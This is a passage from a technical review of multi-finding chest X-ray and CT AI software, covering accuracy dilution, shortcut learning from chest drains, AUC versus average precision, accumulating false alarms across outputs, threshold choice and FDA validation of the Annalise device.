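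The result is strong evidence that adding 74 labels did no harm in this network, but the size of the gain may not apply elsewhere. Draelos and colleagues compared designs using models trained on all 83 labels, so they may have chosen one that suits a broad model. They also trained a separate model for each of the nine findings, but none learned anything (AUCs were about 0.5). Since other groups have trained one-finding CT models successfully, the failure suggests that this network needed many labels to train at all.

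CT may also benefit more from extra labels than X-ray does. A CT scan holds about 70 times as much data as an X-ray, and a label such as "mass" doesn't specify where in the scan the mass is. Labels for other structures in the same scan give the network more to learn from.

### What the X-ray studies compared

The closest X-ray equivalent, the CheXseen experiments by Shi and colleagues, had the opposite result. Removing six disease labels from the same images raised the AUC for the other three diseases by 0.033. This is the best available evidence that learning more findings makes an X-ray model worse at each one, but it comes from one small test set.

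Gündel and colleagues tested another kind of extra output. They first trained a network on the 12 PLCO abnormalities alone. In a second run, the network also outlined the lungs and heart. In a third, it instead predicted roughly where in the lungs certain abnormalities were. Both runs used the same images and classification network as the first. A fourth run kept the location outputs and added the images and 14 labels from ChestX-ray14.

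| Training | Mean AUC | Change in the 12 abnormalities |
|---|---|---|
| 12 abnormalities only | 0.859 | |
| With lung and heart outlines | 0.866 | 11 better, 1 worse |
| With locations | 0.863 | 7 better, 5 worse |
| With locations and ChestX-ray14 | 0.870 | 11 better, 1 unchanged, compared with the row above |

The location labels covered only five abnormalities, including nodules and masses. Four of the five AUCs that fell in that run were for abnormalities without location labels, such as fibrosis and heart abnormalities. We would expect this if the new task took capacity away from findings it didn't help. But the AUCs fell by only 0.001 to 0.007, which could easily be chance.

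In the last run, none of the 12 abnormalities lost accuracy when the network also learned 14 other findings. Masses gained the most, from 0.840 to 0.867. Gündel and colleagues attribute such gains to the additional images, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the images from that of the added labels. The comparison still reflects the choice developers usually face, because longer lists of findings tend to come with more data.

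Other X-ray papers claim that covering more findings helps a model, but they don't compare otherwise similar models. Li, Cao and Zhu (2019) write in *Vispi* that additional classes and training images can improve a model, but their results don't show this. Their eight-finding model had an average AUC of 0.804, while TieNet, a 14-finding model trained on more images, had 0.757. TieNet had a different design and also generated written reports, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of findings.

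Bhusal and Panday (2022), in *Multi-Label Classification of Thoracic Diseases using Dense Convolutional Network on Chest Radiographs*, argue that a multi-finding model reduces missed diagnoses because it can detect a patient's second disease. This is true, but the model can still be worse at detecting the first disease than a single-condition model.

Few controlled X-ray experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to address this question. Researchers in recent papers tend to start with a multi-finding model and try to improve it, often by using the relationships between findings. In *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Srivastava, Gupta and Nath (2025) let each finding's score raise or lower the others. For example, signs of an enlarged heart slightly increase the score for fluid in the lungs. They report a small, consistent gain in validation, but their reported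 AUCs for the plain network and the final system are both about 0.926. Majdi and Rodriguez arrange findings in a hierarchy, with pneumothorax and pleural effusion under pleural abnormalities, and report AUC gains of 10% and 13% over their baseline for two versions of the method. Neither result shows how a single-condition model would have performed.

The X-ray evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule. The measured effects of adding outputs are small in both directions, and smaller than the 0.061 change in AUC in Gündel and colleagues' study when better labels replaced the original ones in the test set.

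### Starting from a pretrained model

A foundation model learns its features before anyone chooses a list of findings. A developer can freeze those features and train a small separate classifier for each finding. Adding a finding then can't affect the others, because no shared weights change. But the frozen features may not include the information needed to detect a particular finding.

Retraining the whole network (fine-tuning) can supply the missing features, but it may also bring back interference. Boya, Magalanadu and colleagues tried both approaches with MedImageInsight, a general medical imaging model from Microsoft, in *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025). The fine-tuned version separated normal from abnormal X-rays with an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.828 for the best of five classifiers using frozen features.

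Some of that gap probably comes from the data, because the frozen-feature classifiers were trained on a sample of 10,000 images and the fine-tuned model on a larger set. The models classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and Boya and colleagues leave a multi-finding version to future work. Their study therefore shows how well a general model adapts to X-rays, but not whether learning more findings makes a model worse at each one.

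*Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on 37 tasks, most of them single findings, using six public datasets and three private ones from China. Five were foundation models that link images with text, and three were conventional networks trained on labels. No model was narrow, but some covered more than twice as many tasks as others. The table gives the results on public data.

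| Model | Tasks covered | Mean AUC, all covered tasks | Mean AUC, the 11 tasks all models cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL (foundation) | 24 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| MedKLIP (foundation) | 24 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| DenseNet (conventional) | 17 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ResNet (conventional) | 17 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| CheXzero, BioViL-T and PsPG (foundation) | 37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.70–0.75 |
| X-Raydar (conventional) | 16 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

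Xu and colleagues suggest that wider coverage may reduce accuracy on rare findings. The three models that covered all 37 tasks performed close to chance on some rare or vaguely defined ones, such as detecting a raised diaphragm.

But the last column doesn't show a simple trade-off between breadth and accuracy. On the same 11 tasks, MAVL and MedKLIP beat the conventional networks despite covering more findings, while the three broadest models did poorly even on the shared tasks. Differences in training are a more likely explanation. MAVL and MedKLIP combined reports with structured medical knowledge and supervised training, whereas CheXzero learned mainly by matching images to the text of reports. CheXzero can be applied to any finding described in words, but it was never trained specifically to detect most of them.

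X-Raydar's AUC of 0.49 in the benchmark is no better than guessing, and it fell to 0.36 on the private datasets, meaning the model usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. That looks more like an error in running the model than a measure of its ability. The paper also gives PsPG's average on public data as 0.52 in one place and about 0.65 in another. The benchmark can rank the models, but it can't isolate the effect of breadth because they also differed in training data and design.

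### Why a high AUC can hide a weak finding

Average AUC is a poor way to check whether learning more findings has made a model worse at any one of them. If the AUC for one finding in a 14-finding model drops by 0.14 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.01. For a rare finding, even its own AUC can be misleading.

In *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space*, Tran, Ngo and colleagues (2026) combined frozen features from two pretrained models and trained further layers to report the 14 labels of MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public dataset. The combined system had an average AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.827 and 0.805 for the two sets of features alone. The label "Pleural Other", which covers less common abnormalities of the lining around the lung, had an above-average AUC of 0.865 but an average precision of only 0.104.

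Average precision measures how many false alarms come with the correct flags. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the images by score and works down from the highest. At each image that has the finding, the researcher records the share of images so far that have the finding, which is the positive predictive value at that point. Average precision is the mean of those values. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores about the same as the finding's prevalence.

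An AUC of 0.865 means that, on average, 13.5% of negative images rank above a positive one. If 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a rare finding, about 1,340 negatives rank above the average positive, far more than there are positives in total. If 3,000 of the X-rays showed the finding, about 945 negatives would rank above the average positive, mixed in with well over a thousand other positives. The AUC is the same in both cases, but a radiologist working down the first list would find very few positives.

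The 83-label CT model shows an even clearer contrast between two findings. Its AUC was 0.952 for heart failure and 0.951 for pleural effusion, but its average precision was 0.040 for heart failure and 0.869 for effusion. Only 18 of the 7,209 test scans had the heart failure label, compared with 1,404 for effusion. An average precision of 0.040 is still about 16 times the score expected from random guessing, so the model had learned something about heart failure, but not enough for anyone to act on its flags.

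Average precision can't be compared fairly between hospitals with different prevalence. But when a narrow and a broad model are tested on the same images, average precision can show a loss on a rare finding that barely changes the AUC.

### Detecting the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung

A chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a pneumothorax, is bright and sharp-edged, and is much easier to see than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Baltruschat and colleagues note that the pneumothorax label in ChestX-ray14 includes patients who already have a drain. A network trained on such images can reduce its error by learning to detect the drain.

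Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues measured how much chest drains can affect pneumothorax detection in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021), using 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. A drain was visible in 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of those without a pneumothorax. A rule that diagnosed a pneumothorax whenever a drain was visible, without assessing the lungs, would therefore have a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 87% and an AUC of 0.81.

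That is better than several of the real models. CheXNet and an earlier multi-finding system based on Gündel and colleagues' work reached at most 0.778. A model dedicated to pneumothorax, which Rueckel and colleagues call Algorithm 1, reached 0.726. Narrowing the task to one finding didn't remove the shortcut.

The final model, Algorithm 2, reached 0.877. It also reported only pneumothorax, but in every positive training image, someone had outlined the air space and an expert radiologist had verified the outline. The outlines focused training on the collapsed lung rather than the drain.

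| Patients with pneumothorax | AUC, Algorithm 1 | AUC, Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

Algorithm 2 was still better at finding a pneumothorax in patients with a drain than in those without one, but the gap was much smaller. Its training images also came from more hospitals, and a few came from the hospital that supplied the test set, so the outlines may not explain the whole improvement.

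The second row matters more for triage because doctors already know about a pneumothorax that they have treated. The patients who need to move up the worklist are those with a pneumothorax and no drain. When Rueckel and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on separating these patients from people who had a drain but no pneumothorax, it did no better than chance.

*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* instead excluded images with drains and reported AUCs above 0.94. Excluding them stops the network from learning the shortcut, but a hospital's worklist includes patients with drains, and the study doesn't show how the model would handle them.

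A multi-finding model seems to offer a third solution, which is to give drains their own label. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that marking the drains in the training images would reduce the bias further, but they didn't test this. Draelos and colleagues included "chest tube" among their model's 74 extra labels, and its AUC for pneumothorax rose from 0.816 to 0.904. But they added the other 73 labels at the same time and didn't report results separately for patients with and without tubes, so the improvement could even come from better use of the shortcut.

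A separate label for drains probably won't stop the network from using them as evidence of pneumothorax, because the pneumothorax output still learns its weights from the pneumothorax labels. If drains and pneumothorax usually appear together, a large weight on the drain feature reduces the error on those labels, whether or not another output reports drains. Training the network to recognise drains might make that feature more accurate and so increase the pneumothorax output's reliance on it. To learn to ignore the link, the network needs images of drains without a pneumothorax and of pneumothorax without a drain.

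A device label still lets the developer find those images, add more of them to the training data, and report accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain. To show that the label itself helps, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the label and compare the results in patients who haven't yet been treated.

### Many outputs and crowded images

Poor results on X-rays that show many findings aren't evidence of accuracy dilution, because a single-condition model has to read those X-rays too. An enlarged heart, old scars and fluid around the lung can mislead it even though it reports none of them.

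A Danish study tested four commercial products on chest X-rays from 2,040 consecutive patients (median age 72) at four hospitals. The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings*. The study covered three findings, including airspace disease, in which fluid or pus fills the lungs' air spaces, as in pneumonia. Each table cell gives the range across the products.

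| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity, normal or one finding | Specificity, four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

Among 100 patients without airspace disease, the products would raise 4 to 15 false alarms for it if the X-rays showed at most one other finding, and 31 to 73 if they showed four or more. Specificity for pneumothorax hardly changed, probably because few other diseases look like a collapsed lung.

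The errors in the published examples fit this explanation. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* describes a patient with fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) in whom all four products reported airspace disease. In another patient, all four mistook a fold of skin for a pneumothorax. Learning fibrosis as a separate finding might help a network distinguish it from pneumonia, so crowded images could be a reason to give a model more outputs. The study can't settle this because it didn't vary the number of findings each product had learned.

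Images with several findings also tend to come from sicker patients, who are more likely to have their X-rays taken in bed. The products had lower specificity on X-rays taken from the front, the usual view at the bedside, so the type of image may explain part of the fall. Sensitivity also varied with the size of the abnormality, from 81% to 100% for larger findings and from 9% to 94% for a small pneumothorax or effusion.

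The radiologists' reports had fewer false positives than the software. For airspace disease, the rate was 11.6% for the reports and 13.7% to 36.9% for the software. The radiologists also had earlier images, side views and clinical information, which the software did not. Louis Plesner, who led the study, told RSNA that most studies test whether AI can detect a single disease, a much easier task than reading X-rays from patients who have several.

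*HydraViT* (2023) seems to contradict the Danish result. Its multi-finding model had an average AUC of 0.798 on X-rays with one labelled finding and 0.863 on those with several. When findings occur together, the presence of one can help a model detect another. In the CT study by Tushar and colleagues, for example, the joint model was better at detecting atelectasis when the patient also had an effusion.

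Both results can be right because AUC measures ranking, while specificity depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose that on crowded X-rays a model scores patients with airspace disease at around 0.9 and those without it at around 0.6. The model ranks the patients almost perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5, chosen on simpler images, would flag nearly all of those without the disease too. The Danish researchers advise hospitals to consider how common and how severe the disease is among their own patients, and to be ready to change the threshold after installing the software.

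## How false alarms add up across findings

A multi-finding model can match the best single-condition model for each finding and still flag too many patients. Each output adds another chance of a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough to move a healthy patient's X-ray up the worklist. A hospital that runs four single-condition products on every X-ray has the same problem as one that runs a single product with four outputs.

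### The chance of at least one false alarm

Consider a patient who has none of the findings on the list. The false-alarm rate for each finding is 1 minus its specificity, so an output with 95% specificity wrongly flags 5% of such patients. If the outputs make their errors independently, the chance that none of them flags the patient is the product of their specificities, and

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (specificity₁ × specificity₂ × … × specificityₙ)

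The table gives this chance for lists of different lengths when every output has the same specificity.

| Number of findings | 95% specificity each | 99% specificity each | 99.9% specificity each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 124 | 99.8% | 71% | 12% |

A specificity of 95% is respectable for one finding but far too low for each of 124. To limit false alarms to 10% of healthy patients, a model with ten outputs needs a specificity of about 99% on each, and a model with 124 outputs needs about 99.9%.

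In practice the errors are rarely independent. A shallow breath or an old scar can trigger several outputs on the same image, which concentrates the false alarms on fewer patients. The exact share depends on this overlap, but it always lies between two limits:

largest single false-alarm rate ≤ chance of at least one false alarm ≤ sum of the false-alarm rates

The share of healthy patients who get at least one false alarm can't be smaller than the highest false-alarm rate for any single finding, because that output alone flags that many of them. It equals that rate only if all the other false alarms fall on the same patients. The share also can't be larger than the sum of the rates, which counts every false alarm as a different patient, and it equals the sum only if no patient gets more than one. When the sum is more than 100%, the upper limit is 100%.

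When false alarms for different findings fall on the same patients, fewer patients get a false alarm, but the total number of false alarms stays the same. Two outputs that each have a 10% false-alarm rate produce 20 false alarms per 100 healthy patients, spread over 10 to 20 patients. The number of patients matters more for ordering a worklist, since a radiologist opens each image once, while the total matters more when a radiologist has to dismiss each false alarm.

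### Four findings at published settings

I use Annalise Enterprise, the US-cleared device for four kinds of finding, as an example because the FDA (2025) lists the accuracy of each of its outputs at several thresholds. The table shows each output at its most sensitive and strictest settings. I leave the device's tension pneumothorax output out of the calculation because nearly all of its flags should coincide with a pneumothorax flag.

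| Finding | Sensitive setting: sensitivity, specificity | Strict setting: sensitivity, specificity | Sensitivity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 97.1%, 88.2% | 90.7%, 96.7% | 6.4 points |
| Pneumoperitoneum (free gas in the abdomen) | 96.2%, 87.9% | 87.6%, 98.4% | 8.6 points |
| Pleural effusion | 96.7%, 86.8% | 87.6%, 95.5% | 9.1 points |
| Vertebral compression fracture | 93.4%, 85.8% | 87.1%, 94.7% | 6.3 points |

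At the sensitive settings, the four specificities multiply to 0.577, so about 42% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The share would be 14% if the false alarms overlapped completely and 51% if they never overlapped. At the strict settings, the share would be about 14% with independent errors, with limits of 5% and 15%.

Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray. Of these, 900 have none of the four findings, and each finding occurs alone in 25 others. If errors on the four findings are independent, the sensitive settings would raise false alarms in about 380 healthy patients and miss about 4 of the 100 findings. The strict settings would raise false alarms in about 125 and miss about 12. The strict settings would therefore flag about 255 fewer healthy patients but miss about eight more findings.

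These figures are an illustrative calculation, not a measured result. The manufacturer tested the findings on four separate sets of X-rays, so nobody counted how many patients had at least one false alarm. Each specificity was also measured in patients who lacked that finding but may have had others, and people with entirely clear X-rays probably trigger fewer false alarms.

Intermediate settings can offer a better trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. Raising the pneumothorax threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 and the fracture threshold from 0.46 to 0.50 lowers sensitivity by less than one point for each finding, and cuts the share of healthy patients flagged from 42% to 36%. The last steps towards the strict settings sacrifice more sensitivity. Raising the fracture threshold again, from 0.50 to 0.55, lowers sensitivity by 5.5 points and raises specificity by only 3.8 points.

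### Seven findings in 477 patients

*Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024) measured how false alarms accumulate in real patients. The researchers ran InferRead DR Chest, a commercial product with 17 outputs, on X-rays of 477 adults at a German university hospital and evaluated seven of the outputs. Two radiologists read every image independently, then settled their disagreements together. For each finding, the researchers chose the threshold that maximized sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's index).

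| Finding | Patients with it | Detected | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 13 | 13 | 0 | 195 |
| Atelectasis | 34 | 28 | 6 | 86 |
| Fracture | 33 | 23 | 10 | 80 |
| Pleural effusion | 66 | 57 | 9 | 56 |
| Pneumonia | 31 | 27 | 4 | 118 |
| Pneumothorax | 6 | 5 | 1 | 56 |
| Tumour | 43 | 38 | 5 | 186 |
| Total | 226 | 191 | 35 | 777 |

Each output seems reliable for ruling out its own finding, since 97.3% to 100% of negative results were correct, depending on the finding. These percentages are high partly because some findings were rare. For example, only six of the 477 patients had a pneumothorax. A stricter test sets every threshold for at least 95% sensitivity. At those thresholds, the software correctly cleared 41% of all patients on average when screening for one finding at a time, and it missed no more than three cases of any finding.

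Combining the seven outputs removed most of that benefit. At the Youden thresholds, only 78 patients (16.35%) had a completely correct result. Another 364 (76.31%) had at least one false positive but no missed finding, and 35 (7.34%) had a missed finding. In 13 of those 35, the software correctly detected another finding, so it would still have flagged them for a valid reason.

For triage, the most important group is the 310 patients with none of the seven findings. The software flagged 248 of them (80%), so its specificity in this group was 20%. Schweikhard and colleagues report a lower combined specificity of 14.55% because they also count 116 patients who had both a real finding and a false alarm, and whose X-rays a radiologist needed to read anyway.

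The independence formula predicts that 88% of the 310 patients would get a false alarm, but 80% did. The gap could be due to overlapping errors or to these patients' healthier lungs. Schweikhard and colleagues found that the software gave higher scores for absent findings when patients were older or had other abnormalities.

With the thresholds set for 95% sensitivity, the software left only 5 of the 310 patients unflagged. Each of the seven outputs alone could clear about two-fifths of patients, but a patient went unflagged only if all seven were negative.

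This is an unusually bad case. The outputs for enlarged lymph nodes and tumours produced nearly half of the false alarms, and both had a specificity below 60%. The product had no European safety certificate at the time of the study. But the researchers chose the thresholds and tested them on the same patients, so the results in new patients could be worse.

### False alarms in newer studies

Newer results are better, but false alarms still accumulate. In the Rome study of INSIGHT CXR, Giuliani and colleagues report specificities between 82.8% and 99.9% for nine individual findings, but 63.9% for all findings together. The combined figure appears to count whole X-rays, since it is lower than the specificity for any one finding. If so, the software raised false alarms on 36% of the X-rays without a finding. Multiplying the nine specificities implies a share of 37%, so treating false alarms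 for different findings as independent is a good approximation here. The true share may be higher, because the reference standard wasn't independent of the software.

The nodule output was the main source of false alarms in Rome. Without it, the formula gives 24% instead of 37%. Removing the output for a widened mediastinum would make almost no difference, because its specificity was 99.9%. The total number of outputs therefore matters less than how many of them often raise false alarms.

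Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. At the factory threshold, the system raised 487 false alarms across its seven outputs, or 0.52 per X-ray, and 540 correct flags. Of the false alarms, 141 were for hazy or solid white areas, 21 for fractures and 21 for pneumothorax.

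Damar and Yaman tested the same product at the same threshold in another Turkish hospital. Its eight outputs raised 181 false alarms in 920 patients, or 0.20 per X-ray. Different counting rules could explain much of the difference between the two studies. Basar and colleagues counted a flag in the wrong part of the image as a false alarm, and they excluded abnormalities that were visible on CT but not on the X-ray. Damar and Yaman accepted any matching finding in the CT report, even one described as "possible".

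The emergency physician in Damar and Yaman's study made 462 false-positive calls across the same eight findings, or 0.50 per X-ray. That was more than twice as many as the software made, though the physician read the X-rays without clinical information, which probably raised the number.

A single output with low specificity can raise as many false alarms as a long list of findings. In a comparison of seven products for detecting lung cancer, specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection*. The least specific product raised false alarms in 41% of patients without cancer, a higher rate than INSIGHT CXR's in Rome with all its findings combined. The researchers warn in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that if every flagged patient went straight to CT, the number of extra scans would vary widely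 by product.

Screening programmes can tolerate fewer false alarms because most participants are healthy. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* reports 0.065 to 0.147 false positives per examination for three AI products used only to detect suspected lung cancer, compared with 0.002 for human first readers. Any false positives from additional findings would add to the products' already high rate.

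In a Nigerian tuberculosis programme, qXR marked 33% of 9,585 people's X-rays as abnormal, while 14% of the people counted as possible tuberculosis cases because of their score or symptoms. Okoye, Ilozumba and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* that most of the other abnormalities were never confirmed. The broader output more than doubled the share of people needing attention, but it isn't clear how much of the increase came from false alarms.

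### Setting thresholds for a whole list

Hospitals often set each finding's threshold separately, without controlling the total number of false alarms. They can instead set a limit on the total first and choose thresholds that fit within it. If the false-alarm rates add up to no more than 10%, no more than 10% of healthy patients can get a false alarm, however much the errors overlap. None of the published settings for the four-finding device meets that limit. Even the strict ones add up to 14.7%, though dropping vertebral fractures brings the sum down to 9.4%.

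The fracture output is intended for the worklists of bone-health clinics, so keeping fracture flags out of the emergency queue is a realistic choice. The clinics can still review suspected fractures later, whereas a collapsed lung needs attention within minutes.

Another approach is to allow more false alarms for urgent findings than for less urgent ones. With the sensitive settings for pneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum and the strict ones for effusion and fracture, about 30% of healthy patients would get a false alarm, compared with 42% if every finding used the sensitive setting. The device would keep its full sensitivity for the two emergencies but miss more effusions and fractures. A hospital can also rank the flags by urgency instead of putting them all in one group, which Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) model in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due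 to AI-Triage Devices*. Ranking doesn't remove any false alarms, but it stops a doubtful effusion from delaying the review of a suspected pneumothorax.

In principle, the harm of each kind of error determines the threshold. If a patient has a probability p of having the finding, M is the harm of a miss and F is the harm of a false alarm, then leaving the image unflagged has an expected harm of p × M and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is better when

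p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the software should flag any finding with a probability above about 2%, but if a miss is only four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 20%. Damar and Yaman note that a missed pneumothorax or mass is much more dangerous than an unnecessary check.

A model's score is often not a true probability. In the German study, reaching at least 95% sensitivity required a threshold of 0.09 for fractures but 0.49 for enlarged lymph nodes. A score of 0.3 would therefore count as positive for a fracture but negative for enlarged lymph nodes. Many factory settings use the same threshold for every output, which gives different sensitivities for different findings.

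A hospital can also let only some outputs change the order of the worklist and show the others when a radiologist opens the image. If only pneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum moved X-rays forward, about 22% of healthy patients would get a false alarm at the sensitive settings and 5% at the strict ones. Patients whose only abnormality is on the display-only list would wait as long for their X-rays to be read as they would without the software. Radiologists would still have to dismiss the false marks, although Basar and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue is a particular risk when flags interrupt other work.

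### One score for the whole image

Whether replacing the separate flags with one abnormality score avoids this problem depends on how the software calculates the score. The Dutch normality score is the highest of ten finding scores, so an X-ray is cleared only if all ten are below the same threshold. This is the same as flagging an X-ray when any of the ten outputs is positive, so false alarms add up as they do with separate flags.

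Averaging the scores lets isolated errors cancel out, but it can also hide a disease that appears alone. Suppose a model scores pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at 0.9 and six other findings at 0.1 each. The average is 0.21, lower than for an X-ray that scores 0.25 on all seven findings. A hospital that prioritized X-rays by average score would read the one with the probable collapsed lung later.

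A single score for the whole image can clear more normal X-rays than separate thresholds for each finding. The single score in the Danish study cleared nearly half of the unremarkable X-rays at 99% sensitivity. In the German study, seven separate thresholds, each aiming for 95% sensitivity, cleared under 2% of patients without a finding. The studies used different products and patients, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of a single score. But a single threshold lets a developer directly choose the balance between misses and false alarms for the whole image.

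Schweikhard and colleagues suggest first using a normal-or-abnormal model to clear some X-rays, then using a multi-finding model to name the findings on the rest. The multi-finding model could raise false alarms only on X-rays the first model had not cleared. But if the first model wrongly cleared a patient, the second could not correct the mistake.

### Adjusting the thresholds locally

Factory thresholds can produce very different false alarm rates in different hospitals. Across the four hospitals in Basar and colleagues' study, specificity ranged from 81% to 95% for pleural effusion and from 73% to 92% for hazy or solid white areas. For the white areas, that means 8 to 27 false alarms per 100 patients without the finding, depending on the hospital. The researchers had only yes-or-no results, not the underlying scores, so they couldn't test whether different thresholds would have narrowed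 the gap.

A hospital can measure the total share of X-rays that software flags within days, without expert labels. Checking specificity takes more work, but patients without a given finding are plentiful. Sensitivity is the hardest to measure because patients with the finding can be scarce. The German study included only six patients with a pneumothorax, and one hospital in Basar and colleagues' study had none among 299 patients. A hospital that raises its pneumothorax threshold to reduce false alarms may have too few cases to tell how many patients the software will miss.

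Local thresholds can also hide differences between groups of patients. In the German study, men tended to get higher scores than women whether or not they had the finding, although the overall analysis of patients with findings was not statistically significant. If that pattern is real, raising a threshold to reduce false alarms in men would cause more missed findings in women.

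## Does each finding need its own validation?

A hospital can set a sensible threshold for a finding only if somebody has measured how well the software detects it. A product with 124 outputs could therefore need 124 separate tests, many for conditions a hospital sees only a few times a year. Companies could skip most of these tests if good results on some findings were a reason to trust the others.

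### Why good results don't carry over

Even a small change in the target finding can change an algorithm's measured accuracy. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, ran one algorithm on X-rays from 5,485 people in a US lung cancer screening trial. For nodules of any kind, its sensitivity was 86% and its specificity 85%. For cancerous nodules, sensitivity rose to 94%, but only 3% of the flags were for people who had cancer. The cancers were probably easier to see than the average nodule, but they were much rarer.

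Sensitivity can differ more between findings that look nothing alike. The three tuberculosis products tested in Germany caught nearly every pneumothorax but missed about half of the enlarged hearts. Each finding also has its own look-alikes. A fold of skin can resemble a pneumothorax, a thickened pleura can resemble fluid, and a loop of bowel under the diaphragm can resemble free gas. Learning to recognise skin folds doesn't teach software to recognise bowel. The harm from a miss also varies. A tension pneumothorax can kill quickly, whereas a missed spinal fracture usually means that treatment for weak bones starts later, so a sensitivity of 90% might be acceptable for the fracture but not for the pneumothorax.

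### The case for testing the whole platform

The alternative is to treat a broad model as a platform. All its outputs use the same network and image processing, so a developer could test these once, on different X-ray machines, patient positions and age groups, and then run a lighter check on each new finding. If a company instead needs two years to collect enough cases of a rare emergency for full validation, patients go without a possibly useful alert during that time. In worklist triage, a radiologist reads every image anyway, which limits the harm a weak output can do.

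A regulator could test a random sample of the findings. Suppose that 15 of a product's 124 outputs were poor. A sample of 20 would miss all 15 about 6% of the time, and the product would pass. Passing all 20 tests would be good evidence that nearly nine in ten outputs were adequate, but a doctor who sees a flag for a misplaced tube needs to know whether that particular output works.

### Five US findings from a 124-finding product

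US practice is much closer to testing every finding. A company normally gets 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For triage software, it also has to supply accuracy results for the findings it names.

Annalise's maker began with pneumothorax, including tension pneumothorax, and the FDA cleared that device in February 2022, 70 days after receiving the application. On 28 March 2023, the FDA cleared two more devices, both called Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma. The company tested the one for pleural effusion and pneumoperitoneum (free gas in the abdomen) on 1,269 X-rays, and the one for vertebral compression fractures on 589.

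Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma* reproduces the company's explanation that the effusion device differed from the 2022 one in a configuration that limits the output to the findings in the application. The company could apparently keep the same software architecture, but it still had to produce new test results.

In April 2025, the FDA cleared a single device for all five findings, which the earlier devices already covered. According to the company's *annalise.ai Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance for Additional CXR Findings*, five was the most findings for any chest X-ray triage product on the US market.

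| Finding | First cleared | AUC at first clearance | AUC in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | February 2022 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| Tension pneumothorax | February 2022 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Pleural effusion | March 2023 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| Pneumoperitoneum | March 2023 | 0.969 | 0.987 |
| Vertebral compression fracture | March 2023 | 0.954 | 0.972 |

The 2025 test set had 3,252 cases from four US hospital network sites, and the company analysed the cases in four separate groups. At least two radiologists read each X-ray, and a third settled disagreements. According to the clearance summary that the FDA published, the company had collected the images for its earlier applications. Those applications describe only 2,807 cases, and the summary doesn't explain the difference.

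Since the images are largely the same, the change in AUC mostly reflects changes in the software. AUC rose by 0.018 for both free gas and fractures and fell by 0.003 for effusion, a drop well within the margin of error. An update can therefore improve detection of one finding without improving detection of another.

However, a developer who tries several versions on the same test images and submits the best one will get an inflated result, even if the software never trained on those images. The summary confirms that the test images were independent of the training data, but it doesn't mention how many versions the company tried.

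Thresholds don't carry over between versions either. In 2023, a threshold of 0.2266 for pneumoperitoneum gave a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 96.2%. In the 2025 version, a threshold of 0.250 gives a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 87.9%. A hospital that kept its old threshold after the update would catch more cases of pneumoperitoneum, but its false-alarm rate for this finding would more than triple, from 3.8% to at least 12.1%. The summary lists five thresholds for every finding except fractures, which have three, and a hospital would have to choose again for each finding.

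### What the US label allows

The clearance includes limits for individual findings. Scarring or a thickened pleura may lower the specificity for effusion. In most of the pneumoperitoneum cases, the gas was on the right or on both sides, so accuracy may differ when it is only on the left. The company tested the fracture output only on upright patients, and the fracture flags are meant for clinicians in bone-health and fracture programmes. The tests for effusion and pneumoperitoneum included patients who were upright or lying on their backs, but not face down. A test of the platform as a whole would probably not have revealed these limits.

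The label allows a hospital to move a flagged X-ray forward in the reading queue, but not to treat the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is well. US regulation also bars triage software from removing cases from the queue or marking a location on the image. The Annalise device never lowers an X-ray's priority.

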